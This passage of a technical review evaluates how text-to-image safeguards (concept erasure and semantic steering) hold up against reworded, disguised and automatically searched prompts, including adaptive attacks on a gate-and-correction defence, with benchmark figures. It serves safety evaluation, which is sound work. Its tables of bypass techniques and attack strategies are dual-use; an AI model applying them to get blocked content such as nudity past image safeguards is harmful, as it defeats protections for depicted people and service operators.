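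The size of the loss is uncertain because it depends heavily on how researchers count nudity. Farashah and colleagues tested MMA-Diffusion prompts on the same unprotected model as Li and colleagues. Their NudeNet rate was nine times Li and colleagues' score, but their LlavaGuard rate was close to that score. If the extra NudeNet detections were mostly false alarms, the prompts really are weak on FLUX.1-dev.

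It makes sense that wording found with CLIP would work less well with T5. An automated search tries strings of tokens until CLIP's vector for the string is close to its vector for the concept. The resulting string often means nothing to a reader. It works because of accidents in how CLIP arranges fragments of words. T5 splits text into different fragments and arranges them differently, so it mostly encodes the string as unrelated fragments.

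Fan and colleagues showed how differently T5 arranges words by searching a vocabulary of more than 30,000 entries for the vectors closest to its vector for "nude". The nearest three were "lean", "deer" and "girl", while language models asked for synonyms gave sensible answers such as "naked" and "unclothed". This test is a little unfair to T5, which is built to read sentences rather than single words. But it suggests that a direction computed from individual words, which several attacks rely on, means little in T5's vector space. The space is also harder to search because T5's grid of text vectors for one prompt has 256 by 4,096 entries, about 18 times as many as CLIP's 77 by 768.

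An attack on CLIP still has a limited route into FLUX.1 through the summary vector, which may help explain why Ring-A-Bell lost less of its effectiveness than the other attacks. A simpler explanation is that many Ring-A-Bell prompts, including samples that Gong and colleagues publish, contain ordinary words for the subject among the fragments, and any text encoder can recognise those words.

These weak attacks make it hard to interpret a low score on a new backbone. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, UCE scored 0.086 and the unprotected model scored 0.075, so UCE gave no protection. Someone used to results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 would still read 0.086 as strong protection. ESD and semantic steering scored 0.021 and 0.016 on the same prompts. If these scores are shares of 1,000 pictures, the difference is five pictures, too few to rank the two methods.

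The Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts are more informative because they produce more nudity for a safeguard to remove. Semantic steering removed 87% of the nudity from Ring-A-Bell prompts and 95% from P4D prompts. ESD removed about 70% from each, and SLD removed none from Ring-A-Bell and 5% from P4D. This is good evidence that semantic steering protects FLUX.1-dev better than ESD and SLD do against these prompts. It is much weaker evidence that steering resists attack, because nobody had searched for the prompts using FLUX.1-dev, with or without steering.

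Stronger attacks on FLUX.1 may exist. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that attacks built for Stable Diffusion did poorly on FLUX.1, but one designed for FLUX.1 restored concepts that several methods had erased. That attack retrains part of the model, which an attacker who can send only text cannot do. It is still unclear whether an attacker could defeat steering on FLUX.1 by searching for the right wording, because Gong and colleagues ran such searches against their own safeguard only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

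## Rephrased and disguised requests

A user can sometimes get a blocked picture just by rewording the prompt. If "car" no longer works, they can ask for an automobile, describe a car without naming it, or write the prompt in French. This takes no optimisation or access to the model's internals, and people also do it without trying to get around a block.

### Kinds of rewording

| Kind | Example | What it tests |
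|---|---|---|
| Synonym or paraphrase | "an automobile" for a blocked car | Whether the method suppressed a meaning or only a word |
| Indirect description | "a purring pet with whiskers that chases mice" for a blocked cat | Whether suppression works when no single word carries the concept |
| Narrower term | "a convertible" for a blocked car | Whether suppression covers every type of the thing |
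| Broader term | "a vehicle" for a blocked car | Whether the model still draws the blocked thing when something else would do |
| Combination of harmless parts | "a horse's body with a man's torso in place of its neck" for a blocked centaur | Whether the model can assemble the concept from things it may still draw |
| Altered spelling or characters | "redcar" for a blocked car | Whether the text encoder still recognises the word |
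| Another language | "une voiture" for a blocked car | Whether suppression in one language carries over to another |

A description points to one concept without naming it, while a combination of parts lists what to draw and may give no clue to what the result is called. Both are hard for a method such as SAFREE, which looks for the particular tokens that express the concept.

A filter that looks for the word "car" misses altered spellings such as "redcar". But a steered model will draw a car only if its text encoder still turns the odd spelling into vectors that mean a car. If those vectors are nearly the same as the usual ones, the safeguard will probably act on them too. So the disguise helps only when its vectors are close enough to those for "car" that the model draws one, but different enough that the safeguard misses them.

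### Synonyms

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, tested how far erasure extends beyond the name of a concept. They used a language model to list 15 equivalent expressions and 15 neighbouring concepts for each of 50 targets (objects, fictional characters and celebrities). The equivalents include narrower terms, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat".

ESD-x removed objects far more effectively when the prompt named them than when it used an equivalent. It cut the rate at which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the object by 96% (from 83.33% to 3.33%) when the prompt used the name, but by only 56% (from 91.60% to 39.92%) for a held-out set of equivalents.

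The way CLIP arranges text vectors helps explain the gap. Xue and colleagues measured a distance of 0.419 between "dog" and "cat" and 0.466 between "dog" and "pig", but 0.539 between "dog" and "guide dog". A method that suppresses everything within a fixed distance of "dog" therefore can't suppress "guide dog" without also suppressing "cat" and "pig".

Their own method adds the equivalents and neighbours to ESD's training:

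loss = ESD loss + mean of w · ‖ε̂(c′) − target‖² + mean of w · ‖ε̂(r) − ε̂_frozen(r)‖²

c′ is an equivalent, which the model learns to treat like the erased name, and r is a neighbour, for which its prediction should stay the same. The weight w, between 0.2 and 1, reflects how certain the language model was about each expression. After this training, the object appeared for 12.81% of the equivalents used in training and 26.31% of those held out. Listing more expressions therefore helps, but the benefit extends only partly to unlisted ones.

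Some older methods seemed to handle synonyms better. In tests by Xue and colleagues, UCE drew the object for only 8.40% of held-out equivalents, but it also damaged related concepts, drawing neighbouring objects only 14.58% of the time, compared with 80.63% for the original model. MACE did less of this damage, drawing the object for 9.05% of the equivalents and the neighbours 68.84% of the time. The damage from UCE may be specific to Xue and colleagues' setup, because *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found that UCE still drew 86.0% of similar objects.

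*Unlearn in Context* (2026) replaces the single keyword in an erasure method's training with varied prompts. Across 50 comparisons of erasure and preservation, the versions trained on varied prompts did better in 37, tied in 6 and did worse in 7.

### Descriptions

The most informative test of descriptions is EMMA, a benchmark of 206 concepts. For most of the concepts, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten synonyms or nicknames, along with five short and five long descriptions that avoid the name. One long description of a dog mentions a loyal companion wagging its tail and eager for a walk. They generated 30 pictures per prompt and used a classifier to check each one for the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier found the blocked object, averaged over 79 everyday objects.

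| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE removed more than 98% of the objects when the prompt named them and 62% when it described them at length. For ESD, the share removed fell from 89% to 50%. UCE removed the smallest share of named objects, but its rate fell the least, from 82% to 66%.

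These figures depend on a classifier, which Wei and colleagues checked against their own labels for four objects. It was 97% accurate on pictures from the original model, but only 65% to 70% accurate on those from the three edited models. The large drop between names and descriptions is probably real, but differences of a few points between methods may not be.

The effect of each method is clearer when compared with the unprotected model. For celebrities, all three methods kept the right face out of at least 97% of pictures made from descriptions, but the unprotected model drew the right person from a short description only 4.0% of the time. For brand logos, MACE reduced the share of pictures containing the logo from 42.7% to 10.2% when the prompt gave the brand's name, and from 20.0% to 13.1% when it gave a short description. MACE therefore removed about three quarters of the logos in the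 first case and about a third in the second. For unsafe content, MACE removed 65% when the prompt named the category and 12% when a long description implied it.

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts, selecting the prompts in advance to avoid weak baselines. For most concepts, GPT-4o wrote prompts that never name the concept, and the researchers kept those that made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw it. A picture generated after erasure scores zero if the concept appears. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the original model's picture for the same prompt, since ideally only the concept should have changed.

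Artistic styles came back most easily. Ten of the 11 methods scored between 0.18 and 0.42, and the other had badly damaged the model. Even a picture without the style loses points for looking different, so these scores are not success rates. But the same measure reached 0.75 for celebrities, so a score near 0.2 probably means the style reappeared in most pictures.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

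Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, which tests narrower terms and added detail. They arranged 79 everyday objects in a hierarchy. At the top are 11 categories, such as "vehicle", and below each category are its objects, such as "car" and "bus". Below each object are versions of it with up to three attributes:

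- size (small, medium or large)
- colour (red, green or blue)
- material (wooden, rubber or metallic)

Each object therefore has 64 prompts: one with no attributes, 9 with one, 27 with two and 27 with three. The full set has 5,056 prompts, and the researchers generated four pictures for each, or 20,224 pictures per model.

The study tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, RECE, SPM (which adds a small trained adapter) and AdvUnlearn (which retrains the text encoder). It checked the pictures with CLIP and three vision-language models, and their results mostly agreed to within two or three percentage points.

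Erasing an object should also erase every version of it, so a model that can't draw a car shouldn't draw a small red car. Across prompts using the object's name and its variants, CLIP detected the object in 92.7% of the original model's pictures. After erasure, the rate was 23.1% with RECE, 24.7% with AdvUnlearn, 28.7% with MACE, 30.0% with UCE, 32.8% with ESD and 34.4% with SPM. The bare name usually produced the object much less often. For example, after four of the methods were used to erase "cup", that word produced a cup in only 8% to 10% of pictures.

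Saha and colleagues also measured how similar each prompt was to the erased name, using CLIP's text vectors and the number of attributes that differed. The methods worked well on prompts close to the name and got worse as the prompts became less similar to it. Every one of these prompts still names the object, so a filter for the word "car" would have caught all the car prompts that got past the erasure.

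Some objects seemed much easier to erase than others, partly because the original model drew them less often. With MACE, a fork appeared in 15.7% of pictures and a teddy bear in 77.2%, compared with 37.3% and 97.4% in the original model. MACE therefore removed 58% of the forks and 21% of the teddy bears, which is still a large difference but smaller than the one between the raw rates.

The results were much worse when the researchers erased a whole category and then prompted the model for its members. The table shows how often CLIP still detected the erased category.

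| Erased category | No suppression | After erasure, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% |
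| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. Erasing "animal" stopped the models from drawing one when asked for "an animal", but they still drew a dog when asked for one. This is expected from methods that work on the name they are given, because "dog" has its own text vectors and editing "animal" doesn't necessarily change how the model handles them.

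Some of these categories are not natural targets. "Kitchen" covers bottles, cups and forks, and "indoor" covers books, clocks and teddy bears. Few people would expect blocking "indoor" to block teddy bears. The results for vehicles, animals, food and furniture are more meaningful, and they are among the worst. A developer who wants to block a whole category will have to list its members as well as name it.

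Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of an object, either together or one after another. Erasing them one after another suppressed the object more effectively. When the researchers erased every variant of "couch" together, the models still generated images of couches.

The benchmark also measures damage to other concepts. The rate at which models drew objects they were supposed to keep fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, and it fell most for objects similar to the erased one. Attributes also moved between objects. When a prompt asked for an erased object with some attribute next to an ordinary object, the ordinary object took on the attribute in 52% to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% before erasure. In one example, a model with benches erased was asked for a wooden bench beside a bird and drew a wooden bird.

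### Joined-up spelling

EMMA includes a simple test of altered spelling. Wei and colleagues attached another word to the front of each name without a space, as in "cutecat". Even with the original model, this reduced the share of pictures showing the requested object from 94.3% to 76.1%, and the share showing the requested logo from 42.7% to 20.6%.

The new spelling did little to get past erasure. For objects, the rate moved from 10.3% to 9.0% with ESD, from 17.4% to 13.2% with UCE and from 1.4% to 2.2% with MACE. CLIP's tokenizer breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, so "cat" may well survive as a piece of "cutecat", and an edit that works on "cat" would then work on it too. (For unsafe content the rates did rise with MACE and UCE, but many of the added words were themselves suggestive of harm, so spelling may not be the reason.)

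Joining two words is a mild disguise, so these results provide little evidence about swapped letters or look-alike characters, which can break a word into very different pieces. The results also come only from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Z-Image encodes prompts with a language model that was probably trained on far more misspelled text than CLIP was. If that model interprets disguised words more reliably, a word filter would offer less protection in Z-Image, while a safeguard that acts on meaning might remain just as effective.

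### Chinese prompts on Z-Image

The benchmarks from Saha and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Fuchi and Takagi all tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. None tested steering, or any model that uses T5 or a general language model as its text encoder. This is a serious gap because a sentence-level encoder might encode a paraphrase more like the original request, which would help a safeguard, or spread the concept over the whole sentence, which would hinder one.

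*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a newer backbone. Its erasure method teaches a model to respond to "cat" as the original model would respond to "dog". At each training step, the edited model generates a picture from a cat prompt and learns to match what the frozen original would do from the same half-finished picture with a dog prompt. The edited model therefore learns from the states it will pass through in use.

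All 1,000 training prompts for the cat were in English and followed simple templates. For the test, the researchers used 100 prompts built from the same templates and a second set with different wording. The second set had 100 English prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 100 English and 100 Chinese prompts for Z-Image. The researchers then used a vision-language model to detect cats in the generated images.

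| Model and method | Cats, familiar templates | Cats, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no suppression | 96% | 99% |
| UCE | 54% | 38% |
| SPM | 39% | 38% |
| *OPSD-Erase* | 0% | 1% |
| Z-Image, no suppression | 100% | 100% |
| Version of ESD | 14% | 52% |
| DVE | 20% | 16% |
| *OPSD-Erase* | 0% | 0.5% |

New English sentences did not weaken UCE or SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Z-Image, the adapted ESD failed on 14% of prompts that used the familiar templates and 52% of the new prompts, half of which were in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues don't report the two languages separately, but the Chinese prompts are the likelier cause of the increase. If ESD had also failed on 14% of the new English prompts, it must have failed on 90% of the Chinese ones.

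The near-zero rate for *OPSD-Erase* shows that English training can carry over to Chinese. The DVE result is also encouraging for steering, since Zheng and colleagues class DVE as a safeguard that leaves the model's weights unchanged. DVE let through more cats than *OPSD-Erase* did, but the new wording did not increase the number.

This test was easy in one respect, because every prompt still named the cat in one language or the other. The test also covered only one harmless concept and two languages that Z-Image's developers intended it to handle. The result could differ if a prompt described a blocked concept indirectly in Chinese, or named it in a language that the encoder handles less well.

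### When the prompt never names the concept

Fuchi and Takagi erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SPM, then asked for a painting of a starry night and got one in Van Gogh's style. It's debatable whether the erasure failed, because the prompt could be a reference to his most famous painting or an ordinary request for a night sky. They also found that the original model drew the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe when prompted only for a landmark of Paris. If a developer had erased the tower, it would be similarly debatable whether its appearance here was a failure or a fair reading of the prompt.

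Researchers have not settled which prompts concept erasure should cover. Kim and Qi write that erasure should prevent a concept "across all inputs", so any appearance of the concept would count as a failure. However, their formal definition covers only prompts that include the concept.

Whether indirect requests are counted can change the measured failure rate a great deal. Suppose a developer erases the Eiffel Tower from a model and makes one picture from each of 100 prompts. Half of the prompts clearly ask for the tower, and it appears in 5 of those pictures. The other half ask for a landmark of Paris, and it appears in 20 of those. The failure rate is 25% if every appearance counts, but 10% (5 out of 50) if only clear requests count. If the original model drew the tower in 25 of the 50 landmark pictures, the erasure removed it from only a fifth of those 25, which the 10% figure does not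 reflect.

Which method looks best can depend on whether the prompt names an object or describes it. In EMMA's object results, MACE leaves the fewest blocked objects when the prompt names them, followed by ESD and then UCE. With long descriptions, UCE does best and ESD worst. MACE is therefore the better choice if erasure should cover only named requests, but UCE may be better if descriptions are a concern.

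Broader and narrower terms raise the same difficulty. If a model still produces a picture of a car after "vehicle" has been erased, Saha and colleagues count that as a failure, but a developer who wanted to block only the general word would count it as a success. *TILDE* (2026) handles the boundary by using a language model to list related concepts, or neighbours, of the target. The list excludes synonyms, subtypes and parts but includes broader terms. "Animal" is therefore a neighbour of "cat", although a correct picture of an animal may show a cat.

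Whether the appearance of a blocked concept counts as a failure depends on why the developer blocked it. The harm from nudity or a real person's face comes from the picture itself, so an appearance matters even if nobody asked for it. The I2P prompts reflect this view, since many never mention the unsafe content they produce. An unrequested car or cat may not matter at all. But a test of whether users can get around a safeguard by rewording should use prompts that a reader would recognise as requests for the concept, and report results for vaguer prompts separately.

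Wei and colleagues checked this by showing 94 of their descriptions to four native English speakers, who had to pick the right concept from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. They made no mistakes on objects but were wrong one time in five on artistic styles. Choosing from a list is easier than guessing without one, so some descriptions that passed the check may still allow a model to draw something else.

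## Automated search for prompts that bring a concept back

A person who rewords a request by hand might try a dozen phrasings. A program can try thousands and use the result of each attempt to choose the next. Kim and Qi write the program's task as a minimisation over z and y:

minimise ‖G′(z, y) − x‖

Here G′ is the suppressed model, z is the noise it starts from, y is the prompt, and x is a picture of the blocked concept. The search succeeds if it finds an input for which G′ again produces the concept. Users of a hosted service often can't choose the noise, so they can vary only the prompt.

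Researchers measure closeness to the concept in different ways. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes several attacks that compare the suppressed model's noise predictions with the original model's. Other searches compare text vectors or use a detector's score.

A search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. CLIP's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, and a prompt has 75 positions between the start and end markers, which allows more than 10³⁵⁰ different prompts. An unsuccessful search with one program and one budget may therefore miss a prompt that works, so the measured attack success rate is usually lower than a more patient attacker could reach. The measured rate can also be too high if the same detector guides the search and later scores the pictures, because the search may find pictures that the detector wrongly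 identifies as showing the concept.

### Access, budget and readability

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only the finished pictures. A grey-box attacker also sees the intermediate result of each denoising step. A white-box attacker has the weights, the code and all other internal details, as is common with open models.

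Other researchers use these labels differently. Gong and colleagues call their attacker grey-box because the attacker knows how the safeguard works but can't change it. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) classes MMA-Diffusion as a white-box attack, while Kim and Qi list it among attacks that need no access to the diffusion model. Both descriptions are defensible because MMA-Diffusion uses the internals of a public text encoder in place of the target's. It is clearer to say whether each attacker needs the target's weights, a similar public model, or only the target's responses.

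| Method | What the attacker needs | What the search looks for | Readable prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | The protected model's weights | Wording that defeats a model's built-in safeguard | Partly |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The protected model's weights | Wording that restores an erased concept | Partly |
| Ring-A-Bell | A public text encoder | Wording whose text vectors carry the concept | Hardly |
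| MMA-Diffusion | A public text encoder | Wording that keeps a forbidden meaning but passes text filters | Hardly |
| SneakyPrompt | The target's responses | Substitutes for words that a safety filter catches | Mostly |

The number of prompts a search can try matters as much as its access to the model. Suppose each candidate prompt has an independent 2% chance of getting past a safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100. Real candidates are not independent, and a search that learns from its failures should do better. If a hosted service limits requests, a search that needs thousands of images threatens it much less than one that needs 30.

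Readability matters because a simple text filter or a human reviewer can easily spot a string of meaningless fragments and may reject it before the image model runs. But if nothing checks the prompt, an unreadable one is as useful to an attacker as a readable one.

### Fixed prompts, fresh searches and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to reuse a fixed set of prompts, which also makes results easy to compare. Shi and colleagues, for example, base their claim of resistance to adversarial prompts on Ring-A-Bell alone. Ring-A-Bell's search doesn't use the protected model, so it can't target weaknesses specific to that model's safeguard.

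Researchers still rely heavily on published attack prompts to test defences. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares a model's activations with and without the prompt during the first 15 of 50 denoising steps and stops the generation if they look unsafe. With a threshold that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless requests, it caught 100% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 95.64% of those from MMA-Diffusion. The researchers trained the detector without any attack prompts, so it can't have memorised them. But those prompts were written years before the detector existed, and someone writing prompts to fool it might get past it much more often.

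A defence-specific search, which runs the attack afresh against the protected model, is a stronger test than a fixed set of published prompts. The same attack name can refer to either test. Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of 81 prompts released for UnlearnDiffAtk and 451 released for P4D, while Gong and colleagues ran a new search with each attack against each safeguard. A fresh search is especially important when developers trained the safeguard against adversarial prompts, because the published prompts may resemble the ones used in training.

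The strongest of the three is an adaptive attack, a defence-specific search that also uses knowledge of how the safeguard works. For instance, if the safeguard has a gate, the search can look for prompts that keep the gate closed.

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* that fixed tests can overestimate robustness, because a model may pass them and still produce the erased concept when the prompt is reworded. They built a team of language-model agents that proposes a test, runs it and uses the result to design the next one. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the best of five other language-model methods. The gain is modest, but it is over other automated testers, not a fixed list of tests.

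### Benign anchors

Gong and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on their method, Dynamic Semantic Steering, so their paper is useful for comparing the tests. The method changes both the text vectors and the cross-attention activations at four steps spread across the 50-step denoising process.

Before it can steer away from a concept, the method needs a harmless destination. Many steering methods use a generic one, such as the empty prompt, which can change the whole picture. Gong and colleagues look for destinations close to the concept, called benign anchors, in four steps:

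1. A language model writes 256 descriptions of the blocked concept, and the text encoder turns them into vectors.
2. The method estimates how densely these vectors fill each part of the vector space, and starts from the description in the densest part.
3. It moves step by step towards lower density, and stops when a step changes the density by less than 5%.
4. It picks the harmless captions whose vectors are closest to the stopping point.

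The researchers took the captions from COCO and removed those that mention or show the concept. The anchors for cats include captions about small dogs and a rabbit, and those for nudity include captions about clothed people outdoors. Nudity appeared in 9.5% of pictures with 64 descriptions, compared with 0% with 256.

Some anchors are less convincing. One of the five that Gong and colleagues list for weapons describes a man cutting something with a knife, so steering towards it could leave a blade in the picture.

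### The gate

The gate reads an activation f from the first cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net and compares it with two averages from the same layer: u, for the 256 unsafe descriptions, and h, for the anchors. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

score = max(0, cos(f, u)) / [max(0, cos(f, u)) + max(0, cos(f, h))]

If a request's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the unsafe average and 0.4 with the harmless one, its score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The threshold is halfway between the highest score of any anchor and the lowest score of any unsafe description. If those scores were 0.50 and 0.58, the threshold would be 0.54, and the gate would open for this request.

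Reading activations inside the network has an advantage over reading the prompt, because a prompt can mention a forbidden thing without producing it, or produce it without mentioning it. Gong and colleagues collected examples of both and found that scores based on text vectors overlapped heavily for the two groups. The gate's score separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. However, the examples did not include prompts written to fool the gate.

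### A correction along one direction

When the gate opens, the method builds a harmless reference ĥ for the prompt by averaging the anchors, giving more weight to those closer to the current activation. The weights don't vary much. With two anchors whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.6, the weights are 57% and 43%.

The corrected activation f′ then has to lie on the line through f that runs parallel to the direction from u to ĥ:

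f′ = f + a(ĥ − u)

Only the number a remains to be chosen. The method picks the value that minimises

‖f′ − ĥ‖² + λ‖f′ − f‖²

The first term rewards getting close to the harmless reference and the second rewards staying close to the original activation. Since f′ depends only on a, this is a simple quadratic with an exact solution:

a = (f − ĥ) · (u − ĥ) / [(1 + λ)‖u − ĥ‖²]

In a two-dimensional example, let the unsafe average u be (5, 2), the harmless reference ĥ be (1, 2), the current activation f be (4, 5) and λ be 0.5. Then f − ĥ = (3, 3) and u − ĥ = (4, 0). Their dot product is 12, and the denominator is 1.5 × 16 = 24, so a = 0.5. The correction adds half of (−4, 0), which moves the activation from (4, 5) to (2, 5). With λ = 0, the activation would move all the way to (1, 5).

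The vertical coordinate stays at 5 in either case, which is useful if it represents something harmless, such as the lighting or the number of people. The size of the correction also depends on the request. An activation that starts at (1, 5) already matches the harmless reference on the horizontal axis, so a = 0 and the activation stays the same, whereas activation addition would change it.

This property is also the method's main weakness. If part of what makes a picture unsafe lies along the vertical axis, the correction can't remove that part.

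### Fixed and searched prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Dynamic Semantic Steering and MACE look equally good on fixed prompts. Gong and colleagues used Q16 to score pictures of sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The safeguards they compared included SafeGuider, which detects unsafe prompts from their text vectors and then searches for safer vectors to use instead.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, fixed | P4D, searched | UnlearnDiffAtk, searched | 200 plain prompts, no search | SneakyPrompt, searched from the same 200 |
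|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.0% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 13.8% | 51.5% |
| MACE | 3.0% | 30.5% | 52.0% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| SLD | 25.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 15.0% | 69.0% |
| SafeGuider | 3.5% | 11.5% | 26.5% | 3.5% | 36.3% |
| Dynamic Semantic Steering | 2.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 2.8% | 17.5% |

The unprotected model scored 97.0% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 95.8% on the 200 plain prompts. Gong and colleagues don't report unprotected rates for the searches on version 1.4, but the unprotected rates on version 2.1 were between 92.5% and 94.5%.

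ESD's rate rose from 11% on the fixed Ring-A-Bell prompts to 83% under the UnlearnDiffAtk search, and MACE's rose from 3% to 52%. Dynamic Semantic Steering also got worse, but by much less, from 2.5% to 19.5%. The Ring-A-Bell results alone showed little difference between it and MACE.

These increases can't be attributed entirely to the fresh search, because Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk also differ in their starting prompts and their access to the model. Isolating the search's effect would require running UnlearnDiffAtk on the unprotected model, replaying the resulting prompts against each safeguard, and comparing the results with those of a fresh search.

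The SneakyPrompt results come closer to a clean comparison, because the search started from the same 200 prompts that the researchers tested unchanged. The rate rose by 13.5 points for MACE, 14.7 for Dynamic Semantic Steering, 37.7 for ESD and 54 for SLD. SLD and ESD had almost the same rate on the unchanged prompts. These increases show how much the search raised the rate over the unchanged prompts, which is slightly different from how much a new search would raise it over old attack prompts.

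SneakyPrompt also shows no clear difference between Dynamic Semantic Steering and MACE. Their rates of 17.5% and 19.8% are consistent with 70 and 79 pictures out of 400 per method, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, Dynamic Semantic Steering does less damage to harmless pictures. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 27.03, compared with 27.09 for the original model and 22.51 for MACE, and its FID was 17.31, against 21.89 for MACE.

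For some other concepts, plain prompts were enough to defeat a safeguard. Plain prompts for weapons succeeded in 76% of pictures with ESD and 69% with MACE, compared with 70% and 48.5% under the UnlearnDiffAtk search. An attacker who can search can also use a plain prompt, so the lower rates under search must reflect different starting prompts or a search that stopped too early. Ring-A-Bell's fixed prompts can also be a demanding test. With ESD, they produced cars in 90% of pictures, compared with 48% for plain prompts.

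### Attacks that use knowledge of the safeguard

Gong and colleagues built the adaptive attacks by giving UnlearnDiffAtk's search access to the gate's score, its threshold and the rule for computing the correction. One version searched for prompts that keep the gate closed. Another let the gate open but searched for prompts that place the evidence of the concept where the correction can't reach it, like the vertical coordinate in the example. A third pursued both goals with the same budget. The table compares them with the ordinary search.

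| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, no knowledge of the safeguard | Attack on the gate | Attack on the correction | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.5% | 17.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| Weapons | 39.0% | 30.0% | 43.5% | 38.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 13.0% | 13.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The highest success rates for adaptive attacks were 25.5% for sexual content, 43.5% for weapons and 25.5% for Van Gogh's style. When Gong and colleagues ran the same prompts on the unprotected model, they succeeded in at least 96% of pictures. Even in these worst cases, the safeguard therefore removed about 73% of the sexual content, 56% of the weapons and 75% of the Van Gogh pictures.

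Knowledge of the safeguard helped the attacks less than one might expect. The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 pictures per test. On that basis, the best adaptive attack succeeded on 12 more pictures than the ordinary search for sexual content and nine more for weapons. If the tests were independent, chance could explain gaps of that size, but not the gain for Van Gogh's style, from 26 pictures to 51.

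The adaptive attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. For sexual content and weapons, the attack on the gate did worse than the ordinary search, although an attacker with more knowledge could always ignore that knowledge and run the ordinary search, and the combined attack did worse than the attack on the correction. More optimisation steps or a better balance between the goals would probably raise the rates, but developers who attack their own safeguard have little incentive to keep going until they succeed. However, the search for sexual content used Q16's score and the evaluation used Q16 too, so some of the successes may be detector errors.

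Gong and colleagues also separated the failures where the gate stayed closed from those where it opened but the correction wasn't enough. For sexual content, in the attack on the correction, the gate missed 2.0% of the pictures and the correction failed on 23.5%. For weapons, the figures were 3.5% and 40.0%. Improving the gate would therefore do little against this attack.

When Gong and colleagues replaced the method's benign anchors with one generic safe anchor and kept everything else the same, the attack on the correction succeeded far more often. Its success rate for sexual content rose from 25.5% to 84.0% of pictures, and the average over the three concepts rose from 29.0% to 83.2%.

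They also measured how much of the evidence for the concept lay outside the correction's direction (lower is better). The average was 0.90 with the generic anchor and 0.56 with the method's own. With the method's own anchors, weapons had the highest value, 0.79, compared with 0.44 for sexual content and 0.46 for Van Gogh's style. That fits the high failure rate for weapons, and poorly chosen anchors such as the knife caption may be part of the cause.

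A test without adaptive attacks would have missed the importance of the anchors. In a separate experiment without these attacks, Gong and colleagues replaced some or all of the anchors with unrelated captions. No pictures showed the concept with the correct anchors, and only 5.6% did when every anchor was replaced, although the pictures then matched their prompts less well.

### Which test suits which deployment

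The right test depends on who runs the model. Attackers who can download it can leave out a steering method altogether, so testing the method against clever prompts tells the developer little about those attackers. An erased model should at least be tested with a prompt search designed for that specific defence, with full access to the weights. Even this can be too easy a test, because people who have the weights can use more than prompts. Weng and colleagues found that erased models which suppressed a concept under simple text prompts produced it again from specially trained text vectors, and from starting noise calculated backwards from a real picture.

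Adaptive attacks matter most for a hosted service that uses a public backbone and a published safeguard. An attacker can build a copy, search it for as long as they like, and send the service only the finished prompts, so the service's request limits offer little protection. Gong and colleagues assume an attacker much like this, who knows the method but can't alter the running system. They also let the attacker optimise the text vectors directly, which someone who can send only words can't do.

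Prompts found on a copy may not work on the service. The service may use a different seed, which defeats many such prompts, or have filters that the copy lacks. Keeping the safeguard's details secret makes an accurate copy harder to build, although the details can leak or an attacker can guess which method the service uses.

If both the model and the safeguard are closed, the most relevant test is a search that uses only the service's responses and has a realistic limit on requests. The owner should also run the fixed prompt sets, since anyone can copy a published prompt. Although a good score on these sets is weak evidence of safety, a bad score is a reason to fix the safeguard before paying for a more expensive test.

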